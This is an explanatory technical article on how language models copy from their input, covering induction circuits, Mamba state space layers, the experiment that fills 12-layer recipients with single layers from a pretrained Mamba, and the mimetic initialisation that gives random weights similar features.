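# Copying single pretrained layers into another model to find which ones carry copying ability

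## How language models copy from their input

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a single character). Most of its predictions rely on patterns in its training text, but some rely on copying from the input. For example, if a tenancy agreement introduces a tenant called Okonkwo-Hale on page one, a capable model can supply the name on page nine, even if the name never appears in its training text. This copying is different from reciting memorised training text, and many ordinary tasks depend on it, such as quoting a document or reusing a variable name in code.

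One way to find out which parts of a trained network supply this ability is a transplant. Researchers copy chosen weights from a trained model (the donor) into a second model (the recipient), leave the recipient's other weights as they were, and test what the recipient can then do or learn.

### Weights, layers and attention heads

A network computes by multiplying and adding, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Random initialisation sets the weights to random values, usually small ones, before training. Starting from these random weights is called training from scratch. Training runs text through the network, measures how badly it predicted each next token (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shifts. Pretraining is the long first round, on a large and general body of text. Fine-tuning continues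 from the pretrained weights on a narrower set of examples.

Most language models are Transformers or contain Transformer layers. A Transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

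h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

so the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but a later layer can use whatever an earlier layer has written into it. At the top of the stack a final matrix turns each vector into a score for every possible next token.

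The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. Three of the matrices turn the residual stream at every position into a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the query, and applies the softmax function to turn the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values using these weights, and the fourth matrix, the output matrix, writes the result back into the residual stream at i. The grid of weights for all pairs (i, j) is the head's attention map. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from, which depends on the queries and keys, is separable from what it moves, which depends on the values and the output matrix.

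The other part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, then multiplies by a second matrix. Only the attention heads move information between positions, so any copying in a Transformer has to go through them.

### The copying and recall tasks

Natural text is a poor place to measure copying, because a model can often guess a repeated word from grammar or general knowledge. Researchers use random strings instead. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, illustrate the copying task with

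abcdefghijk | abcde?

The model must copy the string before the delimiter "|" after it, then emit a stop token. In this example, the next token is f. The letters are in alphabetical order only to make the example easier to read; the experiments draw tokens uniformly at random.

String-level accuracy counts a copy as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each letter right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would reproduce a 100-letter string perfectly in about 37% of attempts. Small changes in per-letter accuracy can therefore look like a sudden gain or collapse in copying ability.

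Associative recall asks for one item and not the whole string. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, give the example

A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2

in which keys and values alternate. When the key C comes up again, the right answer is 7. In the multi-query version the model must answer several keys from one sequence, so C, A and D should yield 7, 6 and 2. The pairings change from one example to the next, which rules out memorising them.

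Both tasks also test length generalisation, which is success on strings longer than any in training. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. A model that has learned a general copying procedure should succeed on strings longer than 50 tokens, whereas one that has learned something tied to the training lengths will fail.

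### The induction circuit

The best-understood copying mechanism in Transformers is the induction circuit, which uses two attention heads in different layers. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces it on the sequence "a b c a b", where the repeated pattern makes c the natural next token.

The first head, in an early layer, is a previous-token head, which attends from every position to the one just before it. At c, it attends to b and writes b's identity into the residual stream at c's position, which now encodes both that the token is c and that b preceded it.

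The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. It builds its keys from the "preceded by" information, so the key at c amounts to "preceded by b". The query at the final b amounts to "b". Because this query matches the key at c, the head attends to c, and its value and output matrices raise the score of c as the next token. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it works on random strings as well as on prose.

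Elhage and colleagues identify the shifted key as the central trick, which explains why the circuit needs two layers. Without the first head, the key at c would describe only c, and a query for b would match the earlier b instead of the token after it. An experiment by Okpekpe and Orvieto fits this account. A one-layer attention model reached 2% on multi-query recall, but the same model reached 99% when they added a short convolution before the queries, keys and values. The convolution blends each position with its near neighbours. Adding it to the keys alone worked as well.

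The copying task requires matching more than one token, because most letters recur in a random 50-letter string over 26 letters, which makes "find the last b" ambiguous. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer can copy by matching the last n tokens, and that it errs only when some run of n tokens occurs twice. The chance of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ for a string of length L over an alphabet of D letters. For the 50-letter string above and n = 5, that is about 0.02%. Their trained Transformer seems to have learned something close to this method. When they planted duplicate runs in the strings, accuracy held for runs of up to four tokens and began to drop at five.

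To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers feed it random tokens and then the same tokens again. Fittschen and colleagues run this test on 16 random strings, each 128 tokens long and shown twice in a row. For every token in the second showing, they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the position just after that token in the first showing. In "a b c a b c", for example, the second b should attend to the first c. The average is the head's prefix-matching score. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 positions would score 1/128, about 0.008, and a randomly initialised model scores about 0.006. Fittschen and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3, and as a previous-token head if its average attention to the preceding position exceeds 0.5. Induction heads are a small minority in larger models too. *Induction Heads as an Essential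 Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, reach 0.3, and that some reach 0.98.

The score measures only where a head attends, not what it then writes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head as one that matches prefixes and whose output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

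### State space layers

A Transformer needs more memory as its input grows, because attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier position. A state space layer instead summarises the past in a state of fixed size. Mamba, an architecture that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, consists of such layers. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) call mixtures of the two layer types the design of choice for frontier models, because attention allows exact recall of recent context, while state space layers store a compressed version and need less memory.

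For one channel of the input, meaning one coordinate of the token vectors followed from position to position, the layer computes

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

Here x(t) is the incoming number, h(t) is the state (a short list of numbers) and y(t) is the output. A sets how much of the old state is kept, B writes the new input into the state, and C computes the output from the state. In older state space layers, A, B and C stay the same at every step. Mamba computes them from each token, which gives A(t), B(t) and C(t). A step size, also computed from the token, controls both A(t) and B(t). A large step erases more of the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a small step barely changes the state.

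This does not look much like attention, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that it can take the same form. Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives, for the third output,

y(3) = C(3) A(3) A(2) B(1) x(1) + C(3) A(3) B(2) x(2) + C(3) B(3) x(3)

Every output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weights form a matrix,

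M(i, j) = C(i) · A(i) A(i−1) … A(j+1) · B(j) for j ≤ i, and 0 otherwise,

whose entry in row i and column j gives the influence of input j on output i. C(i) does the work of a query and B(j) of a key. The product of the A's has no counterpart in ordinary attention. It acts as a fading mask: if each factor is 0.9, an input 50 steps back keeps about 0.5% of its weight, and if each factor is 0.99 it keeps about 60%. (Readers who check the formula in Trockman and colleagues will find the condition printed as i ≤ j, which would let a layer draw only on the present and the future. They also write the recurrence with h(t+1) on the left, one step out of line with the matrix.)

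A Mamba layer has one such matrix per channel, often more than a thousand in total. Trockman and colleagues average these matrices and call the result the layer's attention map, which makes it possible to compare a Mamba layer with an attention head.

### Storage limits and training difficulties

A fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy. Once a state space model has read the delimiter, its output depends on the input string only through the state. Each possible state leads to one output string, so a model with |S| possible states can reproduce at most |S| different strings. There are D^L strings of length L over D letters, so Jelassi and colleagues derive that the model errs on random strings with probability greater than 1 − |S|/D^L. A model whose state has fewer than L·log₂D − 1 bits therefore fails more than half the time. A random string of 1,000 letters needs about 4,700 bits,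 and adding weights doesn't help because the bound depends on the size of the state, not the number of weights. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for associative recall, whatever rule the model uses for writing and forgetting.

The experiments in *Repeat After Me* seemed to support the theory. Transformers learned to copy from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model needed. On strings longer than the training length of 50, Mamba's string-level accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the best Transformer variant stayed nearly perfect up to a length of 1,000. Among pretrained models, a Transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion at looking up numbers in a phone book of 70 entries or more.

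But limited capacity explains a failure to copy only if the model has reached its limit. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, though a model may not learn to use it. A 60-letter string needs under 300 bits, so storage alone seems unlikely to explain a collapse just past 50 letters. Trockman and colleagues therefore conjectured that much of Mamba's trouble with copying comes from difficulty in training rather than limited capacity.

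Counting bits overstates how much a model can recall from its state. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured what trained models can retrieve. Linear attention drops the softmax, which lets a layer combine all past keys and values into one fixed-size table, so it is closely related to the state space layer. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models recalled roughly one pair for every 32 entries in the state. At that rate, a state of about 1,000 numbers holds about 32 pairs, far below the limit from counting bits. The states in real language models are much larger. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer with the state size of their language models on 4,096 pairs, and it retrieved 3,018 with plain linear attention and 3,442 with a variant called DeltaNet.

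So there is room, and the remaining doubt is whether training fills it. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba learns copying and recall only within a narrow band of learning rates, which a coarse search can miss altogether, while Transformers tolerate a wide range. Shape mattered as well:

| Model | Layers | Width | Weights (millions) | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
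| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

The wider Mamba has more state in each layer, so part of its advantage may still come from capacity. But the deeper model has more state in total, and it mostly fails.

Changing only the training gives cleaner evidence. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) describes a two-layer fixed-state model that scored 0.021 on a recall task, which is chance. The same architecture, with the same training budget, scored 1.000 when the distance between the pairs and the query varied during training. The first model therefore failed because of its training rather than its architecture, though this result covers only one task at one length.

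Ordinary language modelling may provide too few examples of copying. In the web text that Lindqvist and Orvieto used, only about 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. After standard pretraining, their Transformer could copy from its context, but a representative linear-attention model could not do so reliably. Fine-tuning on copying then enabled the linear model to reproduce long passages accurately. A model that cannot copy reliably after pretraining can therefore still be well placed to learn how. If that readiness is stored in the weights, some layers may hold more of it than others. Trockman and colleagues tested this by initializing new Mamba models from single layers of a pretrained one.

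## Filling a new model with one pretrained Mamba layer

Trockman and colleagues released their single-layer experiment in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. It followed from a smaller experiment in which one attention layer was enough to give a Mamba model the ability to copy.

### One attention layer among seven Mamba layers

Trockman and colleagues first trained a small Mamba to copy random strings of 50 characters. Its accuracy levelled off, and its attention maps showed layers drawing mostly on recent positions. This is a handicap because, with a 50-character string and a delimiter, the next character to copy is always 50 positions back.

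They then trained an eight-layer Mamba whose fourth layer was ordinary self-attention with a single head. This hybrid perfectly copied 50-character strings, and also 100-character strings, which it had never trained on. In its attention map, each position in the copy attends sharply to the matching place in the original string. The attention layer supplied what was missing, but its head probably finds the matching place using position information that the three Mamba layers below it have learned to add to the token vectors.

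The same change helped the model reproduce strings backwards. A plain Mamba learned this at the training length but failed on longer strings, while the hybrid generalised almost immediately.

Trockman and colleagues also made copying much easier to learn without using attention. They kept all eight layers as Mamba layers and changed only the starting weights of the fourth, using a formula that makes a Mamba layer behave more like attention (mimetic initialisation). If one suitable layer can help this much in a new model, whatever makes a pretrained Mamba good at learning to copy might also be in a few of its layers.

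### The 48 recipients

Pretraining clearly does supply something. A pretrained 24-layer Mamba with 130 million weights, fine-tuned on 50-character strings, learned to copy and generalised well to longer strings. To find out which layers such a benefit comes from, Trockman and colleagues used a larger donor and the following procedure. (They call the donor the teacher and each recipient a student.)

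1. Take a pretrained Mamba with 48 layers.
2. Pick one of its layers, layer i.
3. Build a 12-layer Mamba in which every layer starts with the weights of layer i.
4. Train this recipient on the copying task.
5. Do the same for the other 47 layers and compare the 48 trained recipients.

The donor was almost certainly mamba-370m, a public model with 370 million weights, because the only other pretrained model the paper lists has 24 layers.

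A "layer" here is more than the state space recurrence. Leaving out a rescaling step, a Mamba layer computes

output = X + W₃ { SSM[σ(conv(W₁X))] ⊙ σ(W₂X) }

where X holds the incoming token vectors, conv is a short convolution, SSM is the state space part, σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The transplant copies all of these weights. The paper mentions copying only layers, so the recipient's token embeddings and final output matrix presumably start out random. The twelve copies start out identical, but they can drift apart during training, because each one sits at a different depth and receives different corrections.

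A single Mamba layer can do more than a single attention layer, which may help explain how twelve copies of one layer could learn to copy, even though the induction circuit in a Transformer needs two layers with different roles. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer Mamba reached 99% on multi-query recall, where one-layer attention fails. Adding a convolution let the attention model succeed too, but Mamba still reached 98% after they removed its built-in convolution, so its recurrence must be able to solve the task without it.

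Starting from pretrained weights could make copying much easier to learn, even when all twelve layers began as copies of the same one. More than one layer gave this benefit, but it was especially large for a few, including layer 31, the one the paper names. Trockman and colleagues conclude that the donor's copying ability "may be attributable to a fraction of its layers".

Several layers helped, which suggests two separate effects. Any pretrained layer may have advantages over a random one, such as weights of a workable size, that would help with many tasks. Layer 31 seems to have an additional advantage, and its weights have a distinctive structure similar to what the formula produces. Only this additional advantage is evidence of where a readiness to copy might be located. A recipient with random weights can't isolate it, so the useful comparison is between layer 31 and other pretrained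 layers, which the 48 recipients provide.

### Cost and reliability

Trockman and colleagues don't report how much computing time this experiment took, but their general figures allow an estimate. Most of their training runs took 30 to 60 minutes on two Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs). They tried three learning rates, so 48 recipients would take 144 runs, or roughly 140 to 290 GPU-hours, for each random seed. A seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training data. They used several seeds throughout, and five in the main experiments. Five seeds here would mean 720 runs and roughly 720 to 1,440 GPU-hours, or 15 to 30 days on one pair of GPUs.

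The three learning rates, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001, are a weak point because they leave a fivefold gap between the lower two. Mamba learns to copy only within a narrow band of learning rates, and that band may well differ from one copied layer to the next, since pretrained layers differ in the size of their weights. A layer could then look useless because its band fell into the gap. High scores are safer to interpret than low ones, because a low score may only reflect the learning rates tried. The order of the 48 layers is also less certain. A finer search would take a lot of compute, and Okpekpe and Orvieto's whole study took more than 3,000 runs and about 20,000 GPU-hours.

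The top score among 48 layers may also be partly luck. If all the layers were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the top score would still be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. Averaging over five seeds reduces that noise by a factor of about 2.2, so noise is unlikely to explain a large lead but could explain a small one. All 48 layers also come from a single pretraining run, a limitation that more seeds can't fix. A second run of the same architecture might have its best layer at another depth, or have no layer that stands out.

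### Starting points and the donor's own copying

If layer 31 really is the best of the 48, then it is the donor layer that gives a 12-layer model the best start in learning to copy. Three features of the experiment prevent us from concluding that the donor itself uses layer 31 to copy.

The first is the training that follows the transplant. Runs in the paper last 5,000 steps unless otherwise stated, which is long enough to change a layer considerably. A layer might begin with some generally useful property and learn to copy only in the recipient. That property could be a long memory. The donor was pretrained on sequences of more than 1,000 tokens, so some of its layers may have learned to let their state fade slowly. Such a layer would give the recipient a head start on a task that requires looking back 50 positions, even if the donor used the long memory for something else, such as keeping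 track of a document's subject.

The recipient also gives the layer unfamiliar inputs. In the donor, layer 31 receives token vectors that about 30 earlier layers have processed. In the recipient, the first copy receives bare token embeddings, and each later copy receives the output of the one before it. This matters a great deal in Mamba because a layer uses its input vectors to compute its step sizes, which control what it writes into its state.

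Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, studied two models of seven to eight billion weights built on Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. Each model read a name, then a phone book, and had to return that person's number. A simple classifier trained on the token vectors could reliably tell the wanted entry from the others only after nearly ten layers, and the step sizes began to reflect the difference several layers after that. A layer that stores the right entry in the donor may therefore depend on what earlier layers have computed, and twelve copies of it would have to learn that computation from scratch. So a layer that the donor relies on heavily could still rank low as a starting point.

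The last difficulty is that the experiment left all 48 of the donor's layers in place, so it never tested how the donor performs without layer 31. A pretrained Mamba also has little ability to copy random strings. Jelassi and colleagues tested pretrained Mamba models and Pythia, a family of pretrained Transformers, on copying random strings without training them on the task. The smallest Pythia copied better than the largest Mamba, and a Pythia with 1.4 billion weights came close to 100% accuracy. So the question of which layers a donor like mamba-370m uses to copy random strings may not have much of an answer until someone fine-tunes the model.

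### Evidence from inside pretrained Mamba models

The donor, mamba-370m, can retrieve words from ordinary sentences, and the layers it uses to do this are partly known. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the model in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. Their prompts introduce three people and then mention two of them again, so the next word should be the third name. For example, the right next word after "Ada, Ben and Cleo went to the market. Cleo and Ada gave a book to" is "Ben". The model gets about 96% of such prompts right.

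Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for the important layers with three tests. The first set a layer's output to zero, and the second replaced its input with the input from a prompt containing a different name. In both tests, layers 0 and 39 appeared important, counting from 0. In the third, they disrupted the movement of information between positions in every layer by feeding in values from an altered prompt. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy was back to about 90%. They chose layer 39 first every time, and every final set also included layer 15. Inside layer 39, the convolution shifts each name one position forward, much as a previous-token head does in a Transformer.

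Layer 31 plays a minor part. In an analysis of the connections between layers, it is one of several that pass some information about names to layers 34 and 39. (If Trockman and colleagues count from 1, their layer 31 is layer 30 in this numbering, which doesn't stand out in the study either.) The layer that makes the best-known starting point for copying is not the layer through which the same model returns a name from its context. The two results don't conflict, because returning one name from a grammatical sentence is a different task from reproducing 50 random characters in order.

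*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) also disables components, this time in larger models, to find which ones are in use, and reports results for Falcon-Mamba-7B and two other models. Removing a few heads in two neighbouring layers accounted for most of the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while scores on tests of stored knowledge barely changed. The paper concludes that these heads retrieve information from the context.

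*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) gives more general evidence that different tests rank layers differently. Abbes, Islah and colleagues ranked each model's layers by how much the loss rose when they bypassed a layer, and again by how far fine-tuning moved the layer's weights. In all eight Transformers with up to 14 billion weights, the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions, as bypassing did most harm near the input and fine-tuning changed the layers near the output most. In the Mamba models, including mamba-370m, the rankings agreed somewhat. But in a larger Mamba with the same 48 layers, fine-tuning changed the middle layers most, while bypassing did most harm towards the two ends.

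Neither ranking is specific to copying or measures how well a layer works as a starting point for another model. The rankings show that "important layer" can mean different things even within one network. The 48 recipients provide another measure, and whether it agrees with the others has to be tested.

### Tests that would separate the two

Four changes to the experiment would help show whether layer 31 is only a good starting point or whether the donor also uses it.

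The simplest test would put one copy of layer 31 in the recipient and random weights in the other eleven positions, a design close to that of the hybrid with one attention layer. If layer 31 kept its lead over other pretrained layers, a single copy would be enough to produce the benefit. If the lead disappeared, it must have depended on repetition, perhaps because twelve layers with long memories provide twelve places where a copying mechanism could form during training.

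Keeping the layer at its original depth would only partly address the problem of unfamiliar surroundings, because the layer still wouldn't receive its usual input if the layers below it were random. A 48-layer recipient could preserve the depth exactly, while in a 12-layer recipient the matching position is about the eighth layer. A stricter test would copy layers 1 to 31 together and compare the result with a recipient that has copied layers 1 to 30 and a random layer 31. The difference would show what layer 31 adds when it receives the input it had in the donor.

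Another option is to freeze the copied weights, so that training changes only the rest of the recipient. Success would then depend on what the layer could already do when pretraining ended. With twelve frozen copies, only the embeddings and the output matrix could learn, and a failure might just mean that the layer never received suitable input. Placing one frozen copy among trainable layers avoids that problem, but the trainable layers might learn to copy by themselves. The experiment would therefore need a second recipient, with a frozen random layer in the same place, for comparison.

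All three changes still look for sufficient parts, meaning parts that benefit another model when added to it. Finding necessary parts, whose removal takes the ability away, requires intervening in the donor model. One way is to replace a layer's weights with fresh random ones, called re-drawing, which experiments on Transformers have since used.

For mamba-370m, the timing of the re-drawing would matter. Researchers could fine-tune the donor until it copies well, then re-draw one layer and test the model without further training. Repeating this for each layer would show which ones the fine-tuned model uses, and would take only one fine-tuning run per seed and 48 short tests. Alternatively, they could re-draw a layer before fine-tuning. If the donor then learned to copy more slowly, or not at all, its readiness to learn would depend on that layer. This second version is closer to the question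 Trockman and colleagues asked, but it needs a separate fine-tuning run for every layer.

Removing layers from the donor model can also give misleading results. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed about half of mamba-370m's layers, one after another, with little effect on accuracy. A layer may therefore seem dispensable even if it is useful in the intact model, because other layers can take over.

The opposite error is also possible. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) found that disabling units that specialise in the marker at the start of a text destroyed the ability to find a fact in a long passage. A control disabled other units with activations of similar size. Under this control, a Mamba-2 model still retrieved the fact at rates of 1.00 and 0.97 at two context lengths, but a first-generation Mamba fell to 0.00 at both. The control used only one random selection of units. Still, mamba-370m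 is also a first-generation Mamba, so a collapse after re-drawing layer 31 would be little evidence that copying depends on that layer in particular, unless re-drawing other layers did less harm.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these four tests on the Mamba donor, or a replication of the original 48 recipients. Later work has paid more attention to the initialisation formula. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) tried it in Mamba-2 on a range of synthetic tasks and found no measurable benefit outside recall and length generalisation, and often some harm. Layer 31 could likewise make other tasks harder to learn while making copying easier. A repeat of the experiment could test this by also training the same 48 recipients on a task that requires no copying.

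## What the useful Mamba layers have in common

Trockman and colleagues inspected the weights and attention maps of the pretrained layers to see why some made better starting points for copying than others. Layer 31 has three features that suit the task. The initialisation formula can give random weights similar features without any pretraining, so it can also be used to test whether these features help a model learn to copy.

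### Three marks of layer 31

Layer 31 has a long memory. A layer's average mask is the product of its decay factors (the A's), averaged over all channels and state entries. The mask is a grid in which 1 means an input has not faded and 0 means it is gone. In layer 31, the mask is close to 1 for nearly all current and earlier inputs.

The layer's query and key weights are also correlated. It computes the key-like B(t) from the token vector with a matrix W_B, and the query-like C(t) with a matrix W_C. If the two matrices are similar, a token's query resembles its key, and positions with similar vectors tend to attend to each other.

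The third feature is a band in the attention map, below the main diagonal and parallel to it. The diagonal shows how much each position draws on itself, so a band below it means that positions draw on inputs a fixed distance back, as copying requires. Layer 31 has this band in the map that Trockman and colleagues computed on a 26-character test string. The attention layer in the hybrid model has a similar band.

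Other pretrained layers mix each token with just its near neighbours, so their maps are bright only close to the diagonal. This could help a language model, for instance by joining the pieces of a word, but a recipient that starts from such a layer has to develop a longer memory before it can copy 50 characters.

According to Trockman and colleagues, the layers that work well tend to have correlated weights and masks near 1. Inspection alone can't show whether these features cause the benefit.

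### From a state space layer to linear attention

A Mamba layer doesn't store its decay factors directly. For each entry of the state it stores a negative rate a, and at each step it computes

A(t) = exp(a · Δ(t))

B(t) = Δ(t) · W_B x(t)

C(t) = W_C x(t)

where Δ(t) is the step size. (The paper uses A for the stored rate and puts a bar over it for the decay factor. "A ≈ 1" in its list of initialisation settings means a decay factor near 1.)

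If a is close to zero, every decay factor is close to 1 and their product drops out of the attention map. If the step size is also 1, the influence of input j on output i becomes

M(i, j) ≈ x(i)ᵀ W_Cᵀ W_B x(j)

and the output at position i is the sum of all token vectors up to i, each weighted by M(i, j). With the token vectors as the columns of a matrix X, and up to a transpose, this is

Y ≈ X · Mask(Xᵀ W_Cᵀ W_B X)

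where Mask sets the weight on every later position to zero. This is causal linear attention, with the token vectors themselves as the values.

Mamba computes the step size Δ(t) and the decay A(t) from the input, so Trockman and colleagues couldn't simply set them to 1. For the step size, they set the weights that depend on the token to about zero and the bias to 0.54, because Mamba passes the result through log(1 + eᶻ), which equals 1 at z = 0.54. For the decay, they changed how the layer turns a stored number, A_log, into a rate, a. By default, Mamba sets A_log to log n for the n-th entry of the state and uses a = −exp(A_log), so the rates are −1, −2, −3 and so on. They used a = −exp(−c · A_log) instead, which equals −n^(−c), and chose c from 2, 4 and 8.

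The effect of a rate depends on the step size:

| Setting | Rate a | Step size Δ | Kept after 1 step | Kept after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate, 2nd entry | −2 | 1 | 13.5% | practically nothing |
| Default rate, 2nd entry | −2 | 0.01 | 98% | 37% |
| Default rate, 16th entry | −16 | 0.01 | 85% | 0.03% |
| Formula with c = 8, 2nd entry | −2⁻⁸ | 1 | 99.6% | 82% |
| Formula with c = 8, 3rd entry | −3⁻⁸ | 1 | 99.98% | 99% |

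A rate of −2 with a step size of 1 erases a memory within a few steps. Memory fades more slowly in new Mamba models because their step sizes usually start between 0.001 and 0.1, but many entries of the state still fade well before 50 steps. The formula fixes this for every entry except the first, which keeps its rate of −1 whatever the value of c because log 1 is zero.

A long memory helps with learning as well as storage, because the training signal from a distant input passes through the same product of decay factors. If that product is tiny, the signal carries almost no information about what the layer should have stored.

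### How shared position codes lead to copying

Long memory makes the whole string available, but the layer still has to pick the right character. Trockman and colleagues assume that the layers below have added a position code to each token vector, and that each position in the copy carries the code of the character it must predict. If the string is "abcd" and the copy has reached "ab", the token vectors are

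a+p₁, b+p₂, c+p₃, d+p₄, |+p₁, a+p₂, b+p₃

If W_CᵀW_B is close to the identity matrix, the attention weight between two positions is close to the plain dot product of their vectors. Suppose the vectors for all letters and codes have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. The last vector, b+p₃, has a dot product of 1 with c+p₃ because they share p₃. So the layer draws in c, which is the correct next letter.

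The derivation leaves out matches between identical letters. The last vector also has a dot product of 1 with b+p₂ and of 2 with itself. A trained layer therefore has to give the letters less weight, for example by learning queries and keys that depend mainly on the position codes.

W_CᵀW_B can't be exactly the identity, because the state has fewer entries than the token vectors. But multiplying two vectors by the same suitably scaled random matrix roughly preserves their dot product. For vectors of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√N, where N is the number of state entries per channel (0.18 for N = 32 and 0.09 for N = 128). Setting W_C equal to W_B would therefore be enough to approximate the identity. Trockman and colleagues loosen the match by setting W_C to the average of W_B and a separate random matrix, which gives a correlation of about 0.7 between the entries of W_C and W_B.

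### Writing the marks into random weights

The formula has four parts: decay factors near 1, step sizes near 1, correlated W_C and W_B, and a convolution that starts as the identity, passing each token through unchanged. Trockman and colleagues tested all sixteen on/off combinations with ten seeds each. They trained 24-layer models with a width of 1,024 on 50-character strings and also tested them on strings of 100 and 300 characters.

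In the first-generation Mamba, only the decay factors had a significant effect. Correlating W_C and W_B helped slightly, changing the step size had no apparent benefit, and the identity convolution seemed to do some harm. In Mamba-2, long memory and correlated weights each helped, and the two together helped more. Adding the identity convolution raised accuracy further, to 100% in many cases. These changes reinforced each other most clearly on 300-character strings. Trockman and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to Mamba-2's multiple heads and its lack of linear steps between the convolution and the recurrence.

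The donor in the experiment with 48 recipients was a first-generation Mamba. Its layer 31 has both a long memory and correlated weights, but in random weights of that architecture, long memory accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The simplest explanation of layer 31's lead is therefore that it forgets slowly. The correlation in layer 31 may still be more useful than correlation in random weights, because pretraining may have aligned the weights with particular features of the tokens. Researchers could check this by swapping only the decay rates between layer 31 and an ordinary layer, then training recipients from both.

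The formula also helped the eight-layer model with one treated layer on other tasks. The model learned associative recall quickly and generalised to twice the training length. On reverse copying, it learned faster and generalised better than an untreated Mamba. It beat the hybrid with real attention at sorting tokens from a vocabulary of 512. After training on forward or reverse copying, the treated layer's attention map resembled that of the hybrid's attention layer in the same position. The resemblance was less clear for recall and sorting. The gain in sorting suggests that the formula provides something more general than a copying mechanism.

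Two further experiments tested how the treatment affects capacity. A treated Mamba-2 with a state size of 32 generalised about as well as an untreated one with a state size of 512, so the default initialisation had left most of the larger state unused, at least for this task. An untreated two-layer Mamba-2 struggled to learn even 1,000-character strings, while a treated one could fit strings of around 4,000 characters. For associative recall, the treatment roughly doubled the longest sequence the model could learn, from about 900 to 1,800 or more. These figures are for strings of the same length as in training, and the treated models still failed on much longer ones.

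Trockman and colleagues also compared the formula with pretraining. A model that started from the formula and trained from scratch did about as well at both copying and recall as the fine-tuned 130-million-weight Mamba, and came closest on shorter strings. The pretrained model may have had an advantage on longer strings because it had already seen sequences of more than 1,000 tokens. A few changes to the starting weights can therefore provide most of the benefit of pretraining for learning these tasks, though none of the model's knowledge of language.

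### Why a treated layer outperforms linear attention

The derivation makes a treated layer resemble linear attention, so Trockman and colleagues tested whether Mamba had any advantage by replacing the treated layer with plain causal linear attention. With 32 entries in each query and key, linear attention came fairly close to a Mamba layer with a state size of 32, but Mamba still did somewhat better on strings longer than those in training. Raising the number of entries to 1,024 barely helped linear attention, whereas doubling Mamba's state size to 64 improved its generalisation substantially.

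The Mamba layer and plain linear attention are equivalent only at the start of training, and only in the recurrence. During training, the Mamba layer can change its step sizes and decay factors again, which lets it write some tokens more strongly than others. It also has a convolution and a gate, which plain linear attention lacks. Trockman and colleagues observe that the trained Mamba layer has a perhaps sharper attention map, closer to that of softmax attention. They didn't test which component produces the advantage.

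*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) later measured a similar gap between full Mamba layers and a simplified version with no gate, nonlinear functions or decay. Both followed the same relationship between model size and recall, but the full layer performed roughly as if it had half as many pairs to store.

### The same method in attention layers and MLPs

Before mimetic initialisation was used in Mamba, Trockman and Kolter (2023) developed it for Vision Transformers in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*. Vision Transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Trockman and Kolter noticed that in pretrained models, the product of the query and key matrices often resembled the identity, while the product of the value and output matrices resembled the negative identity. They wrote both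 patterns into random weights.

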